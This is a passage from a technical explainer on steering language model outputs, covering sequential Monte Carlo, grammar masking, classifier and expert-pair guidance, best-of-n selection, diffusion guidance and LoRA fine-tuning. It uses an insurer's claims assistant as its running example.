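3. **Resample.** If a few candidates hold most of the weight, draw N new candidates from the old ones, with replacement and in proportion to weight. Give each the old average weight.

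Programs usually decide when to resample by checking the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w runs over the candidates' weights. It equals N, the number of candidates, when all weights are equal, and 1 when one candidate has all the weight. A program might resample when the effective sample size falls below N/2.

The steps can also be longer than a token. Suppose the insurer allows only words from an approved plain-English list in its explanations, and runs a checker for promises after each sentence. After one sentence, four candidates might look like this, with the permitted mass multiplied over all the tokens in the sentence:

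| First sentence | Permitted mass | Promise? | Weight | Expected copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Your policy covers storm damage. | 0.80 | No | 0.80 | 3.2 |
| We will pay for your roof. | 0.90 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| The storm broke some tiles. | 0.10 | No | 0.10 | 0.4 |
| Please send photos of the roof. | 0.10 | No | 0.10 | 0.4 |

The weights sum to 1, and the effective sample size is 1 / (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01), or about 1.5. That is below 2, so the program resamples. It might draw three copies of the first candidate and one of the fourth, each with a weight of 0.25. The copies share a first sentence but can continue differently. Resampling removes the promise before the model does any more computation on it. This draw also removes the sentence about the tiles, which broke no rule but had a 66% chance of being lost.

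As N grows, the distribution of a text drawn in proportion to the final weights approaches the conditional distribution. The checker defines the rule here, so any promise it misses will remain.

### What the experiments found

Lew and colleagues' paper was a short workshop proposal with demonstrations. Loula and colleagues supplied the benchmarks, comparing seven methods on four tasks, with ten candidates wherever a method needed several. Besides a grammar, they used checks that were too slow to run on every possible next token, such as running half-written code on a test case or simulating a robot's plan. The models were versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, or 70 billion for the data-science task. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure accuracy, except on the molecule task, where they measure how drug-like the result is.

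| Task | Model alone | Masking | Masking and weights | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a robot's goal | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.083 | 0.419 |
| Designing molecules | 0.132 | 0.189 | 0.228 | 0.577 |
| Data-science code | 0.213 | no grammar used | no grammar used | 0.407 |
| Database queries | 0.531 | 0.559 | 0.597 | 0.620 |

Correcting the mask's distortion accounts for only a small part of these gains. The correcting weights alone added about four points on molecules and database queries and nothing on robot goals. The slow checkers mattered more. Masked texts reranked by the checker, with no correction for the mask, scored 0.289 on robot goals and 0.392 on molecules. The results are therefore better evidence that checking texts early and often helps than that masking does harm.

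Many useful checkers are ordinary programs that no engine can translate into a grammar. Running one on the whole vocabulary at every step to rule out invalid tokens, called full masking, is too slow. In *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) instead draw a token first and then check it. If it fails, they remove it and draw again from the rest. The accepted token has the same distribution as under full masking, and the method typically checks only two or three tokens. On a pattern-matching task it took 0.13 seconds per text, compared with 6.91 seconds for full masking.

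This shortcut never computes the total probability of the permitted tokens, which is needed for the weights. Lipkin and colleagues estimate it by continuing to draw until a second draw passes. The estimate is (1 − ψ) / (n + 1), where ψ is the probability of the tokens rejected before the first success and n is the total number of rejections. If one permitted token has probability 0.6 and one forbidden token has 0.4, the estimate is 1, 0.5 or 0.3, with probabilities 0.36, 0.24 and 0.40, and averages exactly 0.6. Sequential Monte Carlo remains valid with such estimates because their errors average out.

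Lipkin and colleagues raised the share of valid JSON documents from 78% to 90% by using five weighted candidates, but the time per document rose from 3.8 to 10.5 seconds. Drawing ten unconstrained documents and discarding the invalid ones reached 85% in 6.2 seconds. Weighting helped on the three tasks where the checker could accept a partial text that had no valid ending. It brought no gain on molecules or pattern matching, where the checker rejected such texts.

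Looking ahead while choosing tokens can reduce the number of candidates needed. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways of doing this. The first masks any token after which the text could not end validly within the length limit. Generation then takes 1.10 times as long as with no constraint, compared with 1.08 times for an ordinary mask. On function calls in JSON, all of this method's outputs were valid, compared with 95.4% for an ordinary mask with 16 candidates. The second method also uses a small statistical model, trained to imitate the main one, to estimate whether the text will end validly. It takes 3 to 10 times as long as unconstrained generation. On database queries with eight candidates, the first method scored 69.0%, the second 69.1% and the ordinary mask 67.2%, so the faster method gave nearly all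 of the benefit on that task.

### Training the model to need less correction

All these methods except plain masking add work to every request. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, September 2026) moves that work into training, so that the model can then use masked greedy decoding.

Training needs no labelled answers. For each input, the model generates three masked candidates by random sampling and a fourth by beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step. A frozen copy of the original model scores all four in two ways, without the mask. The direct score is the average log-probability of the output's tokens given the input, which penalises valid texts that the original model gives low probability. The reverse score is the average log-probability of the input given the output, which penalises vague outputs that could fit any input. Training makes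 a candidate more likely if it beats the average of the other three, and penalises drift from the original model.

Tuccio and colleagues tested Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on three tasks: translating English into written sign-language notation, finding names in text, and sorting scientific abstracts into fields and subfields. The average gain over masked greedy decoding was 9.8 points. The smallest model had both the smallest gain, 1.0 point for sorting abstracts, and the largest, 22.8 points for translation. They trained each configuration only once, so the reported spread reflects the choice of test examples, not variation between training runs.

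They also compared the smallest model with methods that generate ten candidates per input. On translation, the trained model scored 0.554, while importance weighting (0.302) and sequential Monte Carlo (0.236) both scored below plain greedy decoding (0.339). On sorting abstracts, importance weighting scored higher than the trained model, 0.442 to 0.400. Sorting abstracts is the task most like the insurer's, since it fills a JSON record from closed lists of labels.

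Unlike the other methods, GrammarRL rewards outputs with high scores and does not try to preserve the relative odds of valid answers, so an insurer would have to test the trained model's decisions again. Changing the grammar also requires retraining the model.

### When the extra computation pays

The probability of any decision under masking can differ from its probability under the conditional distribution by at most the share of replies that are invalid without enforcement. Both methods remove the invalid texts and redistribute their probability without lowering that of any valid text. If 95% of unconstrained replies are valid, the difference is at most five percentage points. In the A/B example, 90% of replies are invalid, so a gap of 81 points is possible.

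The insurer can measure this share by running some past claims with enforcement switched off. If the share is low, the insurer should first improve the prompt, which costs nothing per claim. If the share is high, a mask is enough for the format, and rejection sampling can handle rarer faults such as promises.

Sequential Monte Carlo is worth the extra computation when a model often breaks the rule despite a good prompt and a checker can detect violations early. This situation usually arises with small models. In *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo*, McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues (2026) wanted a language tutor small enough to run on a learner's own device. With hand-written checkers, they got a 0.5-billion-parameter model to use the intended grammar in as many as 98% of its replies, up from 58%.

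### How the methods fail

Sometimes one text has nearly all the weight, so the effective sample size is close to 1 even with ten candidates. Resampling equalizes the weights, but it can hide a different failure, in which all the surviving candidates descend from one ancestor. Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keep the Lineages Alive* that equalizing the weights returns the effective sample size to its maximum, however many lines of descent have died out. Even if 16 candidates start with equal weights, one round of standard resampling leaves descendants of only 10.3 of them on average.

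One study tested diffusion language models, which fill in blocks of masked positions rather than writing strictly from left to right, and weighted candidates by the model's confidence. On school maths problems, an average of only 1.1 of the 16 original candidates had descendants left after resampling with Dream-7B, and 5.2 with LLaDA-1.5. The study's remedy leaves the weights somewhat unequal after resampling and stops any weight from falling too far below the largest. This raised the LLaDA figure to 10.0 and, in all twelve test settings, increased the share of problems with at least one correct candidate. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) instead restores variety by randomly revising the resampled texts and using a statistical test to accept or reject each revision.

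A program should record each candidate's ancestor as well as its weight. If ten final records all contain `approve` but share one ancestor, their agreement may come from a single early draw and is weak evidence of the model's confidence.

Neither check detects a branch that no candidate entered. With four candidates in the A/B example, all four start with A 66% of the time. Their weights are then equal and their ancestors distinct, but the answer they give has only a 9% probability under the conditional distribution. Running the same claim several times can expose the problem, because a run in which a candidate starts with B will have a much higher average weight.

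## Guiding word choice with a second model

No grammar describes a neutral tone, so an engine cannot mask the tokens that would spoil it. A second model can still estimate how likely an explanation is to turn out neutral. This estimate does the job that future validity does for a format rule, and Bayes' rule shows how to use it. For a wanted property a:

p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, a) ∝ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) × p(a | x, y₁, …, yₜ)

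The first factor on the right is the model's own next-token distribution. The second is the chance that the finished text will have the property if the model continues from token yₜ.

Suppose the model opens an explanation with "You" 50% of the time, "The" 30% and "Sadly" 20%. "You" often leads to "You failed to", so only 60% of the explanations that start with it are neutral, compared with 90% for "The" and 20% for "Sadly". Multiplying each word's probability by its share of neutral explanations gives 0.30, 0.27 and 0.04. Dividing by their sum, 0.61, gives new probabilities of 49%, 44% and 7%. If the estimates were exact at every step, the guided model would sample from the original model's distribution conditioned on the explanation being neutral. It is hard to get good estimates for thousands of candidate tokens at every step without slowing generation too much.

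### Early ways to estimate the second factor

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) guides a language model with a very small classifier, either a single trained layer or a list of topic words. Before each new token, the method, PPLM, makes 3 to 10 small changes to the activations the model has stored for the earlier text, each chosen to increase the classifier's score as much as possible. It then recomputes the next-token distribution. On their own, these changes soon produce unnatural text that only scores well with the classifier, so PPLM also penalises divergence from the original next-token distribution and blends the new distribution with the old one.

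*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) estimates the second factor directly, without changing the activations. Yang and Klein cut each training text off at every token and gave each fragment the label of the finished text, so their classifier learned to predict that label from a partial text. During generation, it scores only the 200 most likely next tokens. In one test, GPT-2 had to complete Shakespeare's couplets with a line that scanned, rhymed and ended a sentence. FUDGE used a separate classifier for each condition and added their log-probabilities, which treats the conditions as independent. It met all three conditions in 44% of cases, compared with 21% for a model trained on the task and none for PPLM. In one couplet, the tenth syllable had to rhyme with "fear", and FUDGE wrote "pretty" first, which left room for "clear". Yang and Klein note that the method can't guarantee the property, because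 the classifier's estimates are approximate.

Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, found a way to score the whole vocabulary at once. They trained a small language model to write in two modes, one with the wanted property and one without. Bayes' rule then converts the probabilities from the two modes into the chance that the text belongs to the wanted class:

p(wanted | y₁, …, yₜ) = P₊ p₊(y₁, …, yₜ) / [P₊ p₊(y₁, …, yₜ) + P₋ p₋(y₁, …, yₜ)]

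P₊ and P₋ are the shares assumed for the two classes before reading the text. Two runs of the small model give this number for every possible next token. GPT-2 XL took 0.060 seconds per token on its own, 0.095 with GeDi and 3.116 with PPLM. Comparing the two modes also cancels out what they have in common. A small model trained on film reviews favours words like "cinematic" in both modes, so the model can make a book chapter more cheerful without turning the chapter into a film review.

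### Experts and anti-experts

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, simplified the two-mode idea to adding and subtracting logits. An expert is a small model trained on text with the wanted property, and an anti-expert is one trained on text without it. For the insurer, these could be neutral decision letters and letters that drew complaints about their tone. If s, s⁺ and s⁻ are the logits of the main model, the expert and the anti-expert, the guided distribution is:

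p̃ = softmax(s + α(s⁺ − s⁻))

The number α sets the strength. With three possible tokens and α = 1, one step looks like this:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model's logits | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Expert's logits | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Anti-expert's logits | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Combined logits | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Probability before | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Probability after | 11.4% | 84.4% | 4.2% |

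At a strength of 0.5 the second token would get 57%, and at a strength of 2 it would get 99%.

The formula only approximates Bayes' rule. At α = 1, it multiplies each token's probability by the factor by which that token changes the *odds* of the wanted class, whereas Bayes' rule uses the change in the class's *probability*. The two factors are similar when the wanted class is unlikely. But if a token raises the chance that a text is neutral from 90% to 95%, the probability grows by a factor of 1.06 and the odds by 2.1. Expert pairs therefore keep steering text that probably already belongs to the wanted class.

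Liu and colleagues tested the method on toxic language. Each system wrote 25 short continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts (1,000 for PPLM, because it was slow), and an automated classifier checked them for toxicity. The table also gives perplexity, which measures how poorly a larger model predicts the text and is lower for more fluent writing.

| System | Chance of a toxic text in 25 | Perplexity |
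|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| PPLM | 51.8% | 32.6 |
| Expert writing alone | 46.4% | 40.6 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| Anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| Expert and anti-expert | 12.8% | 32.4 |

The contrast between the two small models matters more than the quality of the expert, which was often toxic when it wrote alone. The method roughly matched GeDi's toxicity with only about 650 training comments for each small model, and an insurer could probably find that many letters of each kind. The insurer could also turn the guidance on only after the main model has written the `decision` field, so that a change of tone could not change the decision.

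Subtracting logits can favour a token that is very unlikely under both models, a known failure that Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) describe in *Contrastive Decoding*. To improve prose in general, they used a large model as the expert and a small one from the same family as the anti-expert, and favoured the tokens with the largest difference in log-probability. The subtraction penalises repetition and drifting off topic, which are more common in small models' output. But in one example it gave the top score to "NetMessage", a nonsensical continuation. The large model gave it a probability of three in a billion, and the small model gave it a probability tens of thousands of times lower.

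Their remedy is to consider only tokens that the large model rates at least a tenth as likely as its most likely token. This also preserves the correct token when both models give it a high probability. After "unic", for example, both models gave the ending of "unicorn" a probability of about 99%. The difference between them was almost zero, but the ending was still chosen because no other token passed the cut-off. DExperts likewise discards the main model's unlikely tokens before it adds the difference. Any insurer that combines logits should also discard unlikely tokens first.

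### Borrowing the effect of training

The difference between two small models can also be used instead of training a large one. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) measured how chat training changed the logits of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, then added that change to the logits of the 70-billion-parameter version, which had not been trained for chat. For code, they replaced the small chat model with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Python.

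| Test | Large model, untuned | Small expert alone | Large model, guided | Large model, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 3.7% | 82.5% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| School maths | 9.6% | 23.0% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
| Truthfulness, multiple choice | 42.3% | 55.9% | 59.2% | 68.3% |
| Truthfulness, open questions | 53.9% | 81.3% | 85.1% | 79.6% |
| Toxic replies (lower is better) | 67.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
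| Code, writing functions | 62.0% | 68.9% | 70.7% | 89.2% |
| Code, data science | 43.9% | 53.6% | 50.6% | 67.6% |

On the first five tests, guidance closed an average of 88% of the gap between the untuned and tuned large models. By the same measure, the small expert alone closed about 76%, so most of the gain was available without running the large model. On school maths, guidance closed only 53% of the gap. Across two code tests and two sizes of main model, the guided model beat the small expert in one of four comparisons. Liu and colleagues suggest that a larger general model adds little once the small one has specialised.

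Guidance did better when the expert had trained on the exact task. With a 7-billion-parameter expert trained on school maths, the guided large model scored 53.9%, compared with 40.6% for the expert alone and 67.9% for a large model trained the same way. The guided model also followed the layout of the training answers, putting the final answer after the required marker more than 99.7% of the time. The insurer should therefore compare a guided model with the small expert as well as with the unguided large model. If the expert's explanations are equally good, the insurer could use it alone, which is much cheaper than running a large model and two small ones.

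### Different vocabularies and private information

Adding logits token by token requires all the models to share a vocabulary, so they usually have to come from one family. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. Computers store text as bytes, with one byte for each ordinary English letter. The program finds the token sequences that could spell the text so far, including those whose last token runs past its end. It then groups these sequences by the byte that comes next and adds up the probabilities in each group. This gives every model a distribution over the same small set of bytes.

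They used this to guide Llama 3.1 8B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, with the tuned and untuned versions of a 1-billion-parameter model from another family, OLMo 2. On school maths the guided model scored 76.6%, compared with 55.3% for Llama alone and 51.9% for the small expert. On a broad test of knowledge it scored 59.5%, compared with 27.8% for Llama and 35.2% for the expert. On open-ended instructions it only tied with the expert, at 33.5%. These results are more encouraging than those for Llama 2, because the guided model clearly beat both Llama alone and the expert on two of the three tests. The method is slower, however, because the models choose each character separately and an English token averages about four and a half characters.

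The expert and anti-expert can be the same model with different prompts. In *CoSteer* (2026), which requires no training, a small model on the user's device processes each request twice, once with the user's private notes and once without. The device adds the difference between the two outputs to the logits it receives from a large model in the cloud, chooses the next token, and sends only that token back.

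The benefit depends on the helper. Models were asked to reply in four styles, such as concise or uplifting, and a reward model scored the replies. With a 1.5-billion-parameter helper, the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 0.71 to 0.77, compared with 0.83 when the larger model was given the private notes directly. With a 0.6-billion-parameter helper, the average score of a 32-billion-parameter model stayed at 0.76.

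An insurer might use this method to keep medical reports on its own machines, but the cloud provider would still receive the finished explanation, including any diagnosis it mentions. The method also requires a network round trip for every token and access to full logits, which the leading closed models do not provide.

### Guiding with a reward

A judge model may score neutrality on a scale instead of answering yes or no. The target is then the optimum of the training objective with a divergence penalty β, which multiplies the probability of each finished response by exp(r/β) for a reward r. To sample from this optimum one token at a time, a decoder needs to know what each token is worth before the rest of the text exists. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, define the value of an unfinished text as:

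V(y₁, …, yₜ) = average of exp(r/β) over the original model's ways of finishing it

Multiplying each next-token probability by the value of the text including that token, then rescaling, gives exactly the target distribution. If we replace exp(r/β) with 1 for texts that have a property and 0 for the rest, the value is the probability that the finished text has the property, and the rule becomes the Bayes formula that FUDGE uses.

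Because of the exponential, β affects how much risk the decoder takes as well as how strongly it is guided. Suppose one token leads to a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, while another always leads to 0.6. At β = 0.5 their values are 4.19 and 3.32, so the decoder favours the first token even though its average reward is lower. At β = 2 the values are 1.32 and 1.35, so it slightly favours the second. An insurer that cares more about avoiding terrible letters than getting excellent ones should keep β high or give bad letters a much lower reward.

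Nobody can calculate the value exactly for a real model, because the number of possible endings grows exponentially with length. Developers instead generate many endings, score them, and train a model to predict the score from the unfinished text. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026), for instance, uses a value function to rerank candidate tokens during generation.

Small errors in these predictions can add up. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which a model picks *a*, *b* or *c* at random and the rule forbids *c*. A correct decoder would choose *a* and *b* equally often. If the value estimate is 10% too high after every *a*, the decoder chooses *a* 52.4% of the time. The total variation distance from the correct distribution is about 0.02 after one token, but 0.19 after 100 and 0.55 after 1,000. An estimate can also arrive too late. A classifier that recognises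 a harsh phrase only one token after the model has written it can't help the model avoid that phrase.

VGB addresses this by letting the decoder backtrack. At each step, the decoder either adds a token or erases the last one, with probabilities that depend on the value estimates. Late warnings are then useful because the decoder can delete the phrase that caused them. If the scores of finished texts are correct, the process converges to the target distribution over finished texts, even when the estimates for partial texts are imperfect. On tasks such as matching brackets and writing Python test cases, VGB followed the target distribution more closely than simpler samplers did.

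A trained expert pair offers another source of value estimates. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) derives an identity for a model trained all the way to the optimum of reward minus divergence:

log(p_tuned / p_original) = (reward for this token + value after it − value before it) / β

Here value is on a logarithmic scale. The difference between the tuned and untuned models therefore measures how much each token improves the expected outcome. This helps explain why proxy-tuning works without a separate value model. However, real training rarely reaches the exact optimum, and a small model's values may be wrong for the way a larger model would finish the text.

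### Choosing the best of several responses

Best-of-n selection doesn't need value estimates. The system generates n complete responses, scores each one, and returns the one with the highest score. Like rejection sampling, it works with closed models. It can move the distribution only a limited distance from the original model's, because the KL divergence between them is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.2 for eight responses. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) examines when best-of-n stays close to the best possible result for a given limit on divergence if each token depends on those before it.

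Selection works well against common faults. If 20% of explanations are harsh and the judge always ranks them below neutral ones, the chance that all eight are harsh is under three in a million. But selection also amplifies the judge's mistakes. Suppose 1% of explanations contain a warmly worded promise of payment, and the judge gives these its highest score for tone. Choosing the best of eight would then send a promise 7.7% of the time. The insurer should therefore discard any response that fails the promise check before comparing the rest on tone, and measure the rate of promises again after adding selection.

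### Refining the whole text at once

Apart from VGB, all these decoders write from left to right and never return to an earlier word. *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation* (Li, Thickstun and colleagues, 2022) presents a model that works on every position at once. It starts with a random vector for each word and removes a little of the noise at each of 200 steps, until each vector lies close to that of a real word. Because the vectors can change by small amounts, a classifier that takes the whole noisy sentence as input can supply a gradient, the direction to move all the vectors to make the desired property more likely. The program takes three gradient steps for each round of noise removal, with a term that keeps the text fluent.

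This helped most with requirements that span a sentence. When the task was to match a given grammatical structure, Diffusion-LM scored 86.0 out of 100, compared with 17.9 for FUDGE and 76.4 for the better of two ways of decoding from a model trained on the task. It came within two words of a target length 99.9% of the time, compared with 46.9% for FUDGE. On the simpler task of mentioning a given fact, the trained model scored 89.9 and Diffusion-LM 81.2. Diffusion-LM had only 80 million parameters and wrote short restaurant reviews and five-sentence stories. It ran seven times slower than an ordinary model and was worse at predicting text.

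Diffusion language models have since become much larger and faster. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, a survey by Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026), describes open models of up to 100 billion parameters and speeds of thousands of tokens per second. Most of today's models refine tokens instead of continuous vectors. They start from blanks or random tokens and fill in or replace several at each step. Developers can still guide them with a classifier, using Bayes' rule to reweight the tokens at each step.

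A more common method, classifier-free guidance, needs no second model. The same network makes one prediction with the desired condition and one without it, and the sampler combines them:

log p_guided = log p_without + γ (log p_with − log p_without) + constant

This is the same formula as for the expert and anti-expert, but with one network in both roles. At γ = 1 the model follows the condition, and higher values exaggerate the condition's effect. *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter* (2026) trains a small policy to choose the guidance strength during generation with LLaDA-8B, while the language model stays fixed.

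Guidance works best when the model can revise its choices. A basic masked model never changes a token after filling it in, so developers add a step that masks some tokens again. Google's Gemma Diffusion starts from random tokens and can replace any of them. Kuleshov and colleagues illustrate the advantage with molecules, where guided diffusion tends to balance the desired property with a natural structure better than left-to-right models do. Results on molecules are weak evidence about text properties such as the tone of a letter.

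Current models also rarely refine a whole text at once. To handle texts of any length, they write in blocks, finishing each before starting the next. A 150-token explanation would fit in one of Gemma Diffusion's 256-token blocks, so guidance could still change the opening words after the ending had taken shape. With LLaDA's 32-token blocks, the same explanation would take five, and the first would be final before the model began the second.

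## Training a small set of added parameters

Training avoids the extra computation that a second model adds to every token. The developer shows the model good example records and adjusts its weights until it writes similar ones unaided. The loss measures progress and is the average of −log p over the tokens of the example answers, where p is the probability the model gives each token. A lower loss means the model gives the examples a higher probability.

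Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, so each task needs its own copy of the model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) calculated in *LoRA* that one copy of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, takes 350 gigabytes and a hundred copies take 35 terabytes. They instead kept the original weights fixed and trained a small set of added parameters, called an adapter, for each task. One GPT-3 adapter took 35 megabytes, so a hundred adapters and one shared model would fit in 354 gigabytes.

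### Prefix-tuning

*Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) replaced the words of the prompt with trained vectors. The method places artificial positions, ten by default, before the input and trains the activations at those positions in every layer. Later tokens attend to these vectors as if they were words, but the vectors do not have to match any real word. For GPT-2 Medium, the prefix had 250,000 trained parameters, about 0.1% of the model's 345 million.

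The main test was to turn a table of facts about a restaurant into a sentence. On BLEU, a score for overlap with human-written references, prefix-tuning reached 69.7 and full fine-tuning 68.2. When Li and Liang trained only the vectors at the input layer and let the model compute those at the other layers, the score fell to 62.2. On a second dataset, prefix-tuning did much better than full fine-tuning on topics absent from training (45.6 against 27.7) and slightly worse on familiar ones. Full fine-tuning did better at summarising news.

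Prefix-tuning had its clearest advantage over full fine-tuning with 50 to 500 examples, where it scored 2.9 points higher on average. In one case, the fully fine-tuned model gave a restaurant a low customer rating when the table said "average", while the prefix-tuned model got it right. An insurer's explanation also has to match its record. But these results are for GPT-2, and Hu and colleagues found that prefixes were hard to train and that adding parameters sometimes reduced quality. A prefix also takes up input space that the claim documents could use. LoRA has since become the standard method.

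### How LoRA works

Older adapters inserted extra layers into the model, which slowed short single requests by 21% to 30% in Hu and colleagues' tests. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, adds the product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix W instead:

W′ = W + (α/r) B A

Suppose the model's vectors have 4,096 numbers and the rank, r, is 16. A reduces the incoming vector to 16 numbers, and B expands those 16 back to 4,096. The model multiplies the result by α/r, where α is a constant the developer chooses, and adds it to W's output. Training W directly would adjust 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, or about 16.8 million. A and B together have 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, 128 times fewer.

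The rank limits how many independent changes the update can make to a layer. At rank 1, every row of BA is a multiple of the same list of numbers, so the layer can detect only one new pattern in its input and respond in one new direction. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting to a task needs few such directions, and found that a rank of one or two could be enough for GPT-3. They started training with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so that BA is zero and the model initially behaves exactly as it did before.

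### Building an adapter for the claims assistant

The insurer needs a model with public weights, or a provider that still trains models for customers. The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect past claims, each with the record the assistant should have returned. Handlers should rewrite any explanation that is harsh or promises payment, because the model will learn to imitate it.
2. Split the examples into training, validation and test sets, keeping all correspondence about one claim in the same set.
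3. Choose which matrices to adapt, a rank and several candidate learning rates. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the numbers.
4. Train an adapter at each learning rate, save a copy after every pass through the data, and keep the copy that does best on the validation set.
5. Run that adapter and the best prompted model on the test set, with the same judge for both, and compare decisions, tone and promises separately.
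6. Merge the adapter into the model or keep it separate.

The adapted model still needs the format mask, but the mask will distort its decisions less if training has made more of its unmasked replies valid.

Merging means calculating W′ once and storing it, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original. Keeping the adapter separate lets one server hold many adapters and handle requests for all of them together, which is useful for an insurer with different adapters for home and motor claims. It also lets the developer weaken an adapter or turn it off without reloading the model.

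### Choosing the matrices, the rank and the learning rate

Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention blocks, and many developers copied them. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, from September 2025, gives good reason to adapt the feed-forward blocks too. On Llama 3.1 8B, adapters on the attention blocks alone did worse than adapters on the feed-forward blocks alone, even when both had about 250 million trained parameters. Adapting both kinds of block was no better than adapting the feed-forward blocks alone.

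The rank must be high enough for the adapter to store the information in the examples. Thinking Machines Lab roughly estimates that each trained number can store two bits and that each token of training text contains at most about one bit. If the insurer has 5,000 records of 200 tokens each, they contain up to about a million bits. A rank-1 adapter on every matrix of Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million numbers, so it could store about 6 million bits. The two-bit figure comes from very long training on artificial data, so rank 16 would be a more cautious start.

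The learning rate needs more care. Thinking Machines Lab found that the best rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full fine-tuning, across 14 models, and perhaps 15 times for runs of under 100 steps. How the developer sets α determines whether the best rate also depends on the rank. With α fixed at 32, the best rate changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512.

Many developers instead set α to twice the rank, which keeps the multiplier α/r at 2. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) used this setting on a maths dataset and found that the best learning rate under the usual training algorithm fell 14-fold, from 0.001 at rank 2 to 0.00007 at rank 512. The theory in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) predicts a similar, 16-fold drop, because with a constant multiplier the best rate should be inversely proportional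 to the square root of the rank.

Comparing ranks at a single learning rate can therefore lead to a wrong conclusion. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) re-examined a finding that medium ranks were best at passing a preference for cats from one model to another. It tuned the learning rate for each rank and found that the lowest ranks passed the preference on most strongly. *Frozen Factor or Spectral Band?* (2026) chooses the learning rate by a method the insurer could copy. It tries six rates from 0.0001 to 0.01, trains twice at each with different random seeds, and keeps the rate with the best average on the validation set. If the best rate is at either end of the range, it tries one rate further out.

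Careful tuning also removes most of the reason to use a more elaborate version of LoRA. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) reviewed 64 papers on such variants and found that 46 used a fixed learning rate. When they carefully tuned plain LoRA and nine variants, the best scores were within 1–2% of each other. In one test, the popular variant PiSSA needed a learning rate ten times lower than plain LoRA did, so using the same rate for both would have made one of them look worse than it is.

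### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Earlier, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) found that full fine-tuning was better than LoRA for learning new material when models were trained on programming and maths, using either about 100,000 prompt–response pairs or about 20 billion tokens of text. Thinking Machines Lab agrees that LoRA falls behind when the data exceed its capacity, and adds that LoRA can suffer more than full fine-tuning from large batches, in which each training step averages over many examples. On small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, the lab found no difference in loss between the two methods. In reinforcement learning, where the model learns from a score for each answer, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1.

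A few thousand insurance records is well within the range where LoRA and full fine-tuning reached the same average loss. LoRA also needs less computation. For a matrix of width N and a LoRA rank of r, each training step takes 2N² + 6Nr multiplications per token, compared with 3N² for full fine-tuning. At width 4,096 and rank 16, that is 67% as many. But models with the same average loss may still make rare promises at different rates, so the insurer has to measure that rate on its own claims.

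*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (October 2026) reports a less favourable result for LoRA, though a poor choice of learning rate could explain the whole gap. It trained a model to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, and full fine-tuning scored 84.6% and LoRA 82.6% over 15 runs each at rates fixed in advance. LoRA's validation score rose by 3.4 points at a quarter of its planned rate, while full fine-tuning gained only 0.2.

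### The dispute over forgetting

Training an adapter to improve a model's letter writing may make the model worse at tasks missing from the training data, such as following an unusual instruction. Researchers call this forgetting. Frankle and colleagues found less forgetting with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, but that could have been only because LoRA had learned less. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared models with equal scores on the new task. LoRA still usually forgot less, but it forgot more than full fine-tuning at high learning rates.

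They traced the damage to what they call intruder dimensions. A singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix into separate directions, known as singular vectors, each with a strength, its singular value. A singular vector y of the trained matrix is an intruder if it is nearly perpendicular to every singular vector xᵢ of the original:

maxᵢ cos(y, xᵢ) < ε

Here ε is a chosen threshold, such as 0.5. LoRA often added intruders to the ten strongest directions of a matrix, while full fine-tuning almost never did. To test whether intruders cause forgetting, the researchers weakened the strongest one in each matrix after training. In a Llama 2 model trained on maths, reducing these intruders to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. Weakening an original direction of similar strength made forgetting worse, which is good evidence that the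 intruders themselves cause forgetting.

The effect builds up with repeated training. In an experiment that trained a small model on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter before starting the next, the model lost its old abilities faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, and fastest at the lowest ranks. An insurer that updates its assistant every quarter should therefore train a new adapter on the original model each time.

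Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, derived a formula for when an intruder appears. If an adapter's contribution is multiplied by s, the critical value for a layer is:

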